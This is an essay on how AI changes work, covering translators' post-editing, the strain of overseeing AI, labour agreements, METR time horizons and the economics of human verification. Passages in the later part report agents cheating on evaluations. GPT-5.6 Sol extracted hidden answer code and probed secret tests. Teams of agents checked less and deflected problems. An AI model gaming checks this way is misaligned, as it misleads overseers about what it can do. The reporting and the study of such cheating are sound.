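Lower rates would not reduce translators' hourly earnings if post-editing were fast enough. In a 2010 test at the software company Autodesk, 12 translators worked 74 per cent faster on average when they corrected machine output. In a 2018 test by Toral, Wieling and Way, six professionals translated a fantasy novel 36 per cent faster with what was then a new kind of translation system. The table shows how these speed gains and the two price cuts would together affect hourly earnings.

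| | Rate cut by 50 per cent | Rate cut by 70 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 36 per cent faster | 68 per cent of former earnings | 41 per cent |
| 74 per cent faster | 87 per cent | 52 per cent |

Translators lose in every case. After a 70 per cent cut in rates, they would have to work more than three times as fast to earn as much as before. The output of newer systems needs fewer corrections, but a careful post-editor still has to read both the source and the translation.

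Most translators now do some post-editing of machine translations. In a survey by GTS Translation, which sells translation services, 48 per cent did post-editing frequently and 40 per cent occasionally, and 49 per cent said it had significantly influenced the prices clients expected. The percentages suggest a sample of only 207 people. In the larger European Language Industry Survey, 919 freelancers from 49 countries reported an overall fall in both prices and the amount of work in 2024, the first time the survey had recorded both. By 2025 fewer than half of freelance translators thought their work was viable in the long term. These surveys miss people who have already left the profession, so the losses could be worse than reported.

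The decline may have accelerated. In a translators' forum thread, *Are you satisfied with your income as a freelance translator/interpreter?* (2026), one English-to-French translator reports that monthly income fell by 67 to 75 per cent from January 2026, after a tolerable 2025. People with bad news are more likely to post, but Frey and Llanos-Paredes (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, compared about 700 American local labour markets and found that translators' employment grew more slowly where people used Google Translate more. They estimate that without this effect the United States would have had some 28,000 more translation jobs by 2023.

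Publishers have begun to use post-editing for books. In January 2026 the French division of the romance publisher Harlequin replaced many of its translators with AI and freelance post-editors, according to Publishers Weekly's *PEN America Finds Literary Translators Underpaid, Underappreciated*.

All six translators of the fantasy novel said they preferred translating from scratch, even though most worked faster when post-editing. They found the machine's version constraining, although the less experienced ones also found some of its suggestions useful. *Does GenAI Reliance Undermine Translators' Roles and Identities?* (Mao and Zheng, 2026) connects differences in how translators respond to AI to how well they know the technology and how confident they are in their own skills.

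### Tired checkers and contented ones

Supervising AI can be tiring. *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,488 American workers for the consultancy BCG. People whose AI use required a lot of oversight reported 12 per cent more mental fatigue than others, and 14 per cent of AI users had felt a mental fog or similar strain from using or overseeing AI. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey of software developers, two thirds of those who answered the question complained of AI solutions that were almost right, and 45 per cent said that debugging AI code took more time. In experiments published in 2025 with over 3,500 people, participants who used AI for one task and then did another without it became more bored and less motivated.

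Many other people enjoy working with AI. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble to develop product ideas with or without AI. Those with AI reported more excitement and energy, and less anxiety and frustration. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer service agents who received AI-suggested replies while talking to customers. The agents resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour, with the largest gains among beginners, and customers treated them more politely. The BCG survey found lower burnout among people who used AI to get rid of routine tasks. Perhaps the plainest evidence of enjoyment is that some programmers refused to join METR's second trial because they would have had to do some tasks without AI.

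A paper by an MIT student reported that 82 per cent of scientists at a materials company enjoyed their work less after the company introduced AI. The figure is often quoted but should not be relied on, because MIT said in 2025 that it had no confidence in the data.

### How much control explains

Doctorow's explanation is that people like AI when they decide how to use it and hate it when somebody imposes it on them. The evidence partly supports this. The MIT report he cites for the failure rate of companies' AI projects also found employees using personal chatbots for work at over 90 per cent of the companies surveyed, although only 40 per cent had bought an official subscription. People were evidently finding uses for tools they had chosen themselves while their employers' projects struggled. The professionals at Procter & Gamble did not choose whether to have AI, but could largely decide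 what to do with its suggestions.

Control does not explain everything, however. The literary translators disliked post-editing even in an experiment where no agency was cutting their rates. Workers who choose to use AI can also end up overworked. For *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, Ranganathan and Ye (2026) spent eight months studying an American technology company of about 200 people that offered AI tools without requiring anyone to use them. Employees worked faster, took on tasks that had belonged to others, and let work spread into breaks and evenings. Some engineers then had to review and repair code that colleagues who were not programmers had chosen to write with AI.

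Workers with the most control over how they use AI also tend to be more senior, better paid and better at spotting errors, any of which could make AI more pleasant to use. An employer could separate the effect of control from these other factors by letting randomly chosen teams decide which tasks go to the AI, while other teams doing the same work at the same pay follow a fixed procedure.

### What workers have won

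American screenwriters won the clearest protection against becoming post-editors. After a 148-day strike in 2023, the studios agreed not to require writers to use AI and to disclose any AI-generated material they give them. A studio also cannot count an AI-generated script as an existing script and pay a writer the lower rewrite fee for reworking it. Translation agencies do make this kind of saving, by paying translators a lower rate to post-edit machine translations.

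Freelance translators have had much less success, partly because of competition law. American screenwriters bargain as employees, but independent contractors in the United States risk a price-fixing case if they agree on prices with each other. The European Commission relaxed its approach in 2022 for some self-employed people who work alone, but translators still need an agency or an association of agencies willing to negotiate.

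Journalists have enforced an AI clause, but only after the AI was in use. Politico's agreement with its union required the company to give 60 days' notice and negotiate before introducing AI that would substantially affect members' jobs, and to have humans oversee any AI used in newsgathering. In late 2025 an arbitrator ruled that Politico had broken the agreement with two AI products. One of them published live summaries of political events, which had been online long before the ruling.

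ICWA's review suggests German works councils as another model. These elected bodies have a right to a say when an employer introduces technology that can monitor staff. In January 2024 a court in Hamburg refused to let a works council block the use of ChatGPT, because employees used it voluntarily through their own accounts and the employer could not see what they did. The right is strongest against software that scores and times people.

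None of these agreements limits how much AI output one person may have to check in a day. American law does limit the daily workload of people who examine cervical smears for signs of cancer. Congress ordered this after newspapers reported in 1987 that overworked laboratory staff were missing tumours. The resulting rule allows each person at most 100 slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours, which is nearly five minutes per slide. If an imaging machine picks out the areas to examine and the person looks only at those, the slide counts as half, so the limit becomes 200 slides at just under two and a half minutes each. Regulators therefore let laboratories set a faster pace when a machine helps, but they still limit that pace, whereas the radiologists in Doctorow's story have no such limit.

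### What critics say about the book

The most serious objection is that Doctorow infers too much about AI's abilities from who profits by exaggerating them. He shows that AI companies need investors to expect rapid progress, but that doesn't mean progress is slow, just as a drug company's profits don't show that its drug doesn't work. A seller's motives are a good reason to discount claims that nobody else can check, but outsiders can run the programs that agents write. Doctorow says that more chips and training data will not produce a superintelligence, and Washington Monthly's reviewer thinks he settles the matter in two sentences. Neither sentence addresses what happened when companies added more of both.

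Doctorow makes a similar mistake about costs when he argues that AI differs from earlier technologies because each generation of models costs more to train and run. That has generally been true of the most advanced models, but the price of a given level of performance has dropped steeply. Stanford's 2025 AI Index found that the cost of matching GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, fell about 280-fold in two years. For an employer who needs only that level of ability, replacing workers with AI gets cheaper every year, which makes Doctorow's warning about employers more pressing.

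Reviewers who agree with much of the book have other complaints. Front Porch Republic's *LLMs as the Worst of Both Worlds* (2026) says Doctorow should have shown how he reached his conclusions. It also questions his suggestion that artists can hand their drudgery to AI, because some of their skill may come from doing it. ICWA's reviewer thinks the book diagnoses the problem well but says too little about practical steps readers could take and focuses too much on the United States. Pennisi objects that Doctorow mentions the people working behind AI systems mainly to show that the systems are less capable than they seem, and pays little attention to how bad the work can be.

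## The argument that human correction is a passing stage

Many people who accept Doctorow's description of the reverse centaur doubt that the job will last, because they expect AI systems to need less and less correction until they need none. Miessler uses delivery work as an example. People used to drive the van. Next they will drive a mostly automated van, then an automated van will need only a little human help, and finally a robot will do the whole job. Miessler places the reverse centaur about three quarters of the way through this progression.

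This prediction runs together three questions:

- Will people stay in the work at all?
- Will they stay as checkers?
- Will they stay subordinate to the machine's pace and errors?

There could still be many reverse centaurs even if AI systems no longer needed people to check their work. Waymo's depot workers are part of the robotaxi business but do not check the cars' driving. A warehouse picker whose software never made a mistake would still have to keep up with it.

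The argument is strongest about checkers, and it has four premises:

- AI systems fail less and less often.
- Once errors are rare, a human check costs more than it saves.
- AI systems can do whatever checking is still worthwhile.
- Firms will then stop paying people to check.

### How quickly agents are improving

The best-known measure of agents' progress is METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then gives the same tasks to an AI agent. It fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the time a person needed. The agent's 50 per cent and 80 per cent horizons are the task lengths, in human time, at which the curve predicts those rates of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon describes how hard a task is for people, and that the agent may finish it much faster.

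Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists both figures for models released up to April 2026.

| Model and release date | 50 per cent horizon | 80 per cent horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 12 hours | 70 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes |
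| GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version), April 2026 | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours |

Newer models do better. METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), uses longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task AI can finish doubles every 3.6 months.

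The exact horizons are uncertain. Mythos Preview's 50 per cent horizon could be anywhere from 8.5 to 55 hours, and when METR enlarged its set of tasks in January, only five of the 31 longest had measured human times, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The rate of growth is more certain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that errors in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. At the current pace, horizons that were wrong by a factor of 2.3 would shift the date at which agents reach a given task length by only four or five months.

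People who expect AI progress to slow have a poor recent record. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with actual progress over the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical events, had underestimated AI the most. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it.

### From half the time to almost always

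An employer who wants to do without checkers usually needs a success rate well above 80 per cent. METR does not publish a 99 per cent horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. But the published figures allow a rough guess. If success follows METR's curve all the way up, then

99 per cent horizon = 50 per cent horizon ÷ (50 per cent horizon ÷ 80 per cent horizon)^3.31

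The exponent is ln 99 ÷ ln 4 because the odds of success are 99 to 1 at a 99 per cent success rate and 4 to 1 at 80 per cent. For the early Mythos Preview, the formula gives a 99 per cent horizon of about three and a half minutes, roughly a 300th of its 50 per cent horizon. In METR's fit from the spring, horizons doubled every 129 days, and at that rate they take nearly three years to grow 300-fold. A task that an agent completes half the time today might therefore be one its successors complete 99 times in 100 in about three years, and people would have to correct the work until then.

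This guess could be too long, because an agent that becomes reliable at very short tasks may become reliable at half-hour ones soon afterwards. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute ones. The guess could also be too short, because METR's reviewers found that on tasks longer than eight hours, at least 16 per cent of the runs scored as successes were illegitimate.

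Longer tasks need higher reliability at each step, as the earlier example of a 20-step task showed. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time finishes a 100-step task without an error only 37 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent per step, it succeeds about 90 per cent of the time. To succeed 99 times in 100, it can get only one step in 10,000 wrong.

An agent does better if it learns to catch and fix its own mistakes. One that gets 1 per cent of steps wrong but notices and fixes nine out of ten of those errors does as well as one that gets only 0.1 per cent wrong and fixes none.

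Failures also concentrate in certain tasks. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a similar pattern for Claude Opus 4.6, which solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time but only four reliably. A manager can give the agent those four and keep the five it never solved for people, but the other ten are harder to assign because the agent may succeed at a task once and fail at it the next time.

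### How agents do at ordinary work

METR's tasks are self-contained, and a computer can usually score the answers. A real assignment may depend on what was said in last month's meeting or what a particular client dislikes. METR finds that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic test scores it.

The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that agents completed 46 per cent of the two-to-four-hour tasks its researchers delegated in October without help, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent. These are large gains in seven months, but the share of shorter tasks that agents did not complete without help fell by less than a third, from 77 to 54 per cent. Researchers also changed what they delegated, so part of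 the improvement may come from choosing more suitable tasks.

The averages hide wide variation between tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex tasks in inference code, the software that runs a finished model. Someone who only monitors training runs could soon have little to correct, while a teammate working on inference code spends most of the day repairing what an agent wrote.

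*Research acceleration*, a September 2026 report from OpenAI, found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention.

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. The estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, so the figure could reach 100 per cent even if the number of supervisors stayed the same.

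Tests that use real jobs are harder to pass. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that lead its index of general ability. One research group's work is a narrow sample, but even tests with a wider range of jobs tend to leave out those with unclear or changing requirements. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UpBench*, took 322 paid jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork, from translation to engineering, and had experienced freelancers write the marking criteria. They used only fixed-price jobs with a single deliverable and clear requirements, so the test would not include a client who keeps changing the brief.

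Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that AI agents perform far better on tests than at work. He used data from OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of tasks that agents inside each company complete 80 per cent of the time. Faisal reports Naam's estimates as 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's tests for the same models were 33 and 41 times as long. Naam also finds that the task length at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

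Naam acknowledges several objections, including that some of the delegated tasks may have been impossible. If a fifth were, even a perfect agent could complete only 80 per cent. Researchers who trust agents more will also give them harder problems, which lowers the success rate even as the agents improve. The true gap may therefore be smaller than 33-fold, but it would have to be far smaller before OpenAI's researchers could stop checking two-hour tasks.

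### Fewer failures, more corrections

When an AI system rarely fails, checking every output is a waste of money. In the earlier example, a 15-minute check stopped being worthwhile at a success rate of about 97 per cent if a missed error wasted ten hours, and about 99.7 per cent if it wasted 100 hours. This arithmetic is hard to dispute for a single task, but a company's total correction work also depends on how many tasks it gives to AI.

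Suppose a company gives agents 1,000 tasks a month and 20 per cent fail, so people have to correct 200. The agents improve until only 2 per cent fail. Because they are now so useful, the company gives them 20,000 tasks a month, of which 400 fail. People now have to correct twice as many tasks as before, even though the failure rate is a tenth of what it was.

| | 1,000 tasks, 20 per cent fail | 20,000 tasks, 2 per cent fail |
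|---|---|---|
| Corrections needed | 200 | 400 |
| Hours of correction, at one hour each | 200 | 400 |
| Hours to check every task, at 15 minutes each | 250 | 5,000 |
| Hours to check one task in ten | 25 | 500 |

The company will be tempted to cut the 5,000 hours of checking, since each failure takes 12.5 hours to find and one hour to fix. If it checks one task in ten, it will find at most about 40 of the 400 failures. Customers will run into many of the others. Correction work would then move from reviewers, who check output before customers see it, to the support workers who handle complaints.

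The total number of human corrections may be rising at OpenAI, even as its agents fail less often. In mid-August its research staff used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, and by October agents ran for an average of 5.7 workdays per researcher each day. Use therefore grew by more than 80% in about two months, much faster than the failure rate fell. Running time is not a count of tasks, so this does not prove that total corrections rose, but it makes a fall unlikely.

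The number of tasks cannot grow like this where demand is limited, as in radiology. If the company in the example still had 1,000 tasks, the lower failure rate would leave 20 corrections. Waymo's total number of interventions likewise depends on how fast its intervention rate falls and how fast its fleet grows. The number of people correcting AI will shrink first in work where demand for the product has little room to grow.

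### When AI systems check each other

To replace a human reviewer, an AI reviewer only has to catch about as many errors for less money. The research on vigilance suggests that this is a low standard, because bored people are poor at spotting rare mistakes. An AI reviewer can also read every line, which Microsoft's engineers no longer did when they merged 1,211 changes in a day.

AI reviewers were already good at finding some kinds of fault in 2024. McAleese and colleagues, in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a version of GPT-4 to criticise code that people had inserted bugs into. It caught more of these bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported more problems that did not exist. People working with it made fewer false reports than it made alone. Current models are far more capable, though in Bun's rewrite the reviewing agents still missed the assertions that removed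 necessary code.

Automated checks are weakest where quality is hard to define. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that human maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed the automated tests in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, because the code was poor or broke their projects' conventions. In METR's November update, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. But Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on that task, while every model a year earlier had been clearly below it.

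Agents also sometimes cheat on the checks. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer to one task, and in another it used intermediate submissions to uncover information about secret tests. Its 50 per cent horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if METR counted it as success. METR considered neither number reliable. A company that relied on such tests without looking for cheating could greatly overestimate what its agent can do.

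METR looks for cheating with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and then several people review the suspicious runs. Software does much of the searching, but people make the final decision. Many checking jobs will probably change in this way first.

Different AI models often make the same mistakes, which limits the value of adding more AI reviewers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong on one set of test questions, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when the models came from different companies. If every available model misses the same one error in ten, no number of AI reviewers will catch more than 90 per cent of errors.

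Agents may also check less when they work together. In November 2026 Srinivasan and colleagues published *Aligning AI Teams*, a study of why teams of agents can behave less safely than a single agent on software and consulting tasks. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group does less because others could act. Agents in teams checked less and more often ignored or deflected problems. Having the agents criticise one another did not reliably help, but making one of them the safety lead did.

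In October OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model, many with formal versions. The next day it revised 14 manuscripts and withdrew three others because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. A proof checker such as Lean would reject a proof with that mistake. Most office work has no equivalent of Lean, and an early error can spread through a month of later work before anybody notices.

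AI systems will probably take over most checking where a test can settle whether the work is right. For other work, they can reduce how much people have to read, but a company that relied on them entirely would be trusting the same kind of judgement that produced the work.

### Whether firms will drop the checker

The incentive to remove human checkers grows as AI speeds up the rest of the work. Coey (2026) explains why in a post on the economics of centaurs. Suppose a worker spends half their time programming and half coordinating with colleagues. Halving the coordination raises output by a third. If AI does all the programming, halving the coordination doubles output, because coordination is now the whole job. The same applies to checking. A two-day review that was acceptable when a program took a month to write seems intolerable when it takes an hour.

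This gives firms a reason to stop checking before it is safe. In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent said they would hypothetically trade 40 per cent of their team's headcount for three months of access to the most advanced agents. OpenAI's interviewees nevertheless complained about "AI slop" and the agents' poor research judgement.

A firm that stops checking also stops learning how often its AI fails. It could avoid this by checking a random sample. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 0.3 per cent of outputs are wrong, it would need to check about 1,000 and find no errors. At 15 minutes each, that takes 250 hours, whether the AI produces 20,000 outputs or two million. The firm would have to repeat the check when it changed the model or the kind of task, and the result would be only as reliable as the checkers. But a few auditors could replace a large department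 of reviewers, and they would have a better job because they wouldn't have to keep up with the machine.

The argument that most human checkers will no longer be needed is strong for routine work where errors cause only small losses. It is weaker where one error can be disastrous, because a sample of 1,000 cases is too small to measure a failure that happens once in 100,000.

### What happened to centaur chess

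Centaurs first became famous in chess, which is also the best-known example of people becoming unnecessary to the partnership. IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, but people could still help engines for years afterwards, for instance by comparing the suggestions of several programs. According to Coey, the best human-computer teams beat both the best engines and the best people from 2005 to around 2014. In one open tournament in 2014, centaurs won 53 games and unaided engines won 42. An unaided engine came first in a similar event in 2017.

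It is hard to say when humans stopped adding anything to chess engines. Correspondence chess allows engines and gives players days to think about each move, but almost all top-level games now end in draws, so a player slightly better than the engine would seldom get a chance to show it. Still, human help mattered for about 17 years after a machine first beat the world champion, and has mattered little since. Workers in a field where AI has overtaken the best people may therefore still be useful to it, though perhaps not permanently.

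Chess is unusually easy to hand over to a machine. The rules do not change, both players can see the whole board, and the result shows who played better. Engines can improve by playing millions of games against themselves. Programming and mathematics have some of these advantages, because a computer can score many of the answers, and AI has improved fastest in those fields. An engineer choosing a research project may wait years to find out whether it was a good choice, and may never learn what the alternatives would have produced.

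Once engines could play better alone, chess players also had no harder version of the game in which the engines still needed help. Employers do have longer tasks to give AI agents, and OpenAI found that as its agents improved, researchers gave them longer and higher-level work. By the rough estimate above, the early Mythos Preview was right at least half the time but less than 99 times in 100 on tasks that take a person between three and a half minutes and 17 hours. Both limits rise as models improve. Someone who corrects an agent's hour-long tasks this year could be correcting its week-long tasks in two years' time, provided they can still judge them, so that person would still have correcting to do even though each task needed it only for a time.

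## The argument that a division of labour will last

Some economists expect people and AI systems to settle into a lasting division of labour, however reliable the systems become. They argue that people will have to do some part of the work, that this part will become more valuable as the rest gets cheap, and that there will be enough of it to employ many people. Even if they are right, the people who stay in the work could be checking a machine's output or working under its direction.

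The argument depends on all three premises. Work can be reserved for humans without employing many people, as with royal assent to British laws, which only the monarch can give. Work can also remain both human and plentiful without paying well, as inventory clerks found after software took over their pricing and record-keeping.

### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

Suppose a job takes a person ten hours, eight for doing the work and two for checking it. An agent takes over the doing, but a person must still check everything. If the person waits for the agent to finish each job, then

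output per person, compared with before = 10 ÷ (2 + 8 ÷ agent's speed)

where the agent's speed is measured in multiples of the person's.

| Agent's speed | Hours per job | Output per person |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the person's | 10 | 1 |
| 4 times | 4 | 2.5 |
| 10 times | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| 100 times | 2.08 | 4.8 |
| Instant | 2 | 5 |

Output rises at most fivefold, however fast the agent is. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made a similar argument in 1967 about computers with several processors.

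A person who checks one job while agents work on others reaches the limit much sooner. Enough slow agents running at once can keep a checker fully occupied, and faster agents then don't increase output. Output can rise further only if people spend less time checking. A company that checked one job in ten would spend an average of 12 minutes per job on checking, and its limit would be fiftyfold. The lower limit therefore holds only as long as a person must check every job.

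A bottleneck doesn't guarantee anyone's job either. If output per person rises fivefold, a company needs its whole staff only if customers buy five times as much. If they buy only twice as much, it needs 40 per cent of its staff. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took the hopeful view in May 2026, when he said that if AI did 90 per cent of a job, everyone would do the other 10 per cent. The economist Joshua Gans replies in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that lawyers in this position might have less legal work to do. Clients might have to buy ten times as much to keep them all busy.

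### What people might keep

Four main roles might remain human: saying what is wanted, verifying the result, acting in the physical world and bearing legal responsibility. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) gives a similar list for science, assuming that AI does nearly every computer task better than people.

People already get help with saying what they want, although this looks like the safest of the four because it is hard to see how a machine could replace a customer's own wishes. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists usually supplied the idea when developing a specific research question, but often asked the AI what to investigate when looking for a direction. A bigger problem for the argument is that this work needs few people. One person can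 instruct a thousand agents. The instructions will need revising once the first results come back, but that is unlikely to give a thousand people full-time work.

Verification could employ far more people, at least for work that no test can settle. The best objection is what Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, call the "codifier's curse": experts who correct an AI's output also produce the examples that teach its successors to work without them. In some fields, software already does much of the checking. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) credits proof checkers such as Lean with removing a critical bottleneck in theoretical computer science. People may still have to decide whether the right things were checked. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) suggests that scientists may go from designing their own checks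 to judging whether an agent's checks are appropriate, which would presumably take less of their time.

Physical work employs the most people of the four, and robots are still clumsy at much of it, but they are improving. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a robot that soldered cables into 108 electric motors in a little over five hours. It took 159 seconds per motor, not counting safety pauses, while experienced workers averaged 141 seconds, and 322 of its 324 soldering operations succeeded. With pauses included, the robot could finish about 500 motors in 24 hours, while a worker on an eight-hour shift would finish about 200. This was one repetitive task at a fixed station, unlike repairing the plumbing in an old house. Physical work will probably keep many people employed for years, but there is no obvious reason it should do so permanently.

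The law can reserve work for people, whatever machines can do, by requiring a licensed professional's signature or human oversight of the kind described in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. But legislators can change the law, and a company can bear responsibility without employing a person to sign for each decision. Waymo is responsible for its cars without putting a licensed driver in each one. Catalini and colleagues expect companies to compete on their ability to insure what their agents do, which would take a lot of capital but might not take many experts, though they would have to be very good.

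### When every task has to go right

The most careful case for the second premise, that the human part gains value, comes from Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*. The title refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer used the disaster to describe production in which one bad step can ruin everything. Gans and Goldfarb apply this idea to the tasks within a single job. They multiply the quality of the tasks together instead of adding it up:

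output = quality of task 1 × quality of task 2 × … × quality of task *n*

Imas's *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* assumes that a worker has a fixed number of hours and that the quality of each task done by hand is proportional to the time spent on it. It also assumes that a machine does any task it takes over at a fixed quality, which frees the worker to spend longer on the others.

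Suppose a job has five tasks, and the worker does each at a quality of 1. A machine can do any of them just as well.

| Tasks automated | Quality of each task left to the worker | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 1.67 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | None left | 1 |

Output is highest when the machine does three tasks. The worker then has enough time to do the other two better than the machine would. Output would rise even if the machine did its three tasks only a little over half as well as the worker used to. To replace the worker entirely without reducing output, the machine would have to do the last task as well as someone who spends the whole day on it, which here means at a quality of 5.

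The result depends on the assumption that extra time keeps improving the work. A lawyer who spends five hours on a contract instead of one may do it better, but is unlikely to do it five times better. If extra time did not improve the work, the employer could use the time saved only to take on more jobs or employ fewer people. The workers' future would then depend on demand, as in the bottleneck example.

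Even if the assumption holds, the worker's gains may not last. Growiec (2021), in *Automation, Partial and Full*, finds that automating some steps of a task raises demand for human work on the rest, while automating all of them reduces it. The change can be abrupt. Imas gives the example of a company that could spend $10 million to automate one of a worker's tasks. If the worker has 19 other tasks, the company still has to employ the worker, but if this is the last one, it saves the whole wage. A reader commenting on the article applied this to office workers: "you will be more and more valuable - until suddenly, you're not". Rising pay is therefore poor evidence that a job is safe.

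Imas also uses the model to explain why a lorry driver may be more likely to lose their job than a management consultant, although AI can already help with more of the consultant's tasks. Driving makes up most of the driver's job, so a company that automates it can do without the driver. A consultant whose data analysis and slides come from an AI is still needed to talk to clients.

### When checking is the scarce input

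Catalini and colleagues build their model on two costs. The cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the result is

cost to verify = expert's wage × time until a mistake shows ÷ expert's experience

A compiler finds a programming error in milliseconds, but it may take years to learn that an investment was bad, and someone has to be responsible for it in the meantime. Experts can often foresee the outcome from experience, but if their wages rise faster than their experience, they cost more per check than ordinary checkers.

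A company can safely hand a task to an agent if the agent costs less than a worker and checking its work costs less than the company is willing to spend. As computing gets cheaper, more tasks meet the first condition but not the second. Catalini and colleagues call the difference between what agents can do and what people can afford to verify the "measurability gap", and expect it to widen.

This result assumes that cheaper computing reduces the cost of doing work but not the cost of reliably checking it. In Catalini and colleagues' model, using AI to check AI makes checking look cheaper but creates false confidence, because the two systems share blind spots. Studies have found such shared errors, but the model simply assumes that they are serious. If companies could build AI checkers that failed in different ways from the agents, the gap could shrink.

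Verification also stays human partly by definition. Once people turn a check into something a computer can measure, such as a software test, the check counts as execution in the model. Human verification could therefore shrink to almost nothing without contradicting the model.

Scarcity also does not mean that companies will employ more checkers. Catalini and colleagues call the present human-in-the-loop arrangement unstable. Companies hire fewer beginners, so fewer people become experts, and the existing experts train their replacements. A company that does not have to pay for its agents' failures may also find it profitable to skip the checks. In Catalini and colleagues' model, more human verification is desirable, and they look to liability rules and insurance to make companies pay for it.

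### Keeping people able to check

A company with excellent automated checking might still keep some human experts in case the checking fails. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, ask how much expertise such a company would choose to maintain, given that skills fade without practice. Their simulated companies bear the full cost of every missed error and expect their staff to lose skill, so the results do not depend on greed or complacency.

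| | Weaker automated checker | Stronger automated checker |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught while the checker works | 86.8 per cent | 99.3 per cent |
| Errors caught when it first fails | 75.0 per cent | 21.5 per cent |
| Errors caught ten periods later | 77.8 per cent | 71.5 per cent |
| Errors missed in the long run | 15.0 per cent | 8.8 per cent |

The company with the stronger checker lets its employees' skills decline and benefits on average. But it is very vulnerable when the checker fails, even though it starts retraining at once. The key assumption is that human skill also helps while the checker is working, but helps less as the checker improves. If people mattered only when the checker failed, a better checker would not in itself make their skill less valuable.

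Retraining takes time, so a company that needs protection as soon as a failure starts has to hold skill in reserve. Suppose people lose 10 per cent of their skill each period and new training takes four periods to have an effect. The company then has to start with about 37 per cent more skill than it needs to stay above the minimum until the training works.

In the simulation, a rule that people must always be able to catch at least half the errors without the checker raises costs by about 15 per cent for the company with the stronger checker. Some industries already have broadly similar rules. American reactor operators must work at least seven eight-hour or five 12-hour shifts every three months to keep their active status, and an airline pilot needs three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days.

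This could be a lasting reason to employ people, but probably in modest numbers. The company could also install a second, independent checker or suspend work until the first was repaired. Gan and Gan say their model offers "no general justification for maximizing the human share of work".

### Whether there is always another last task

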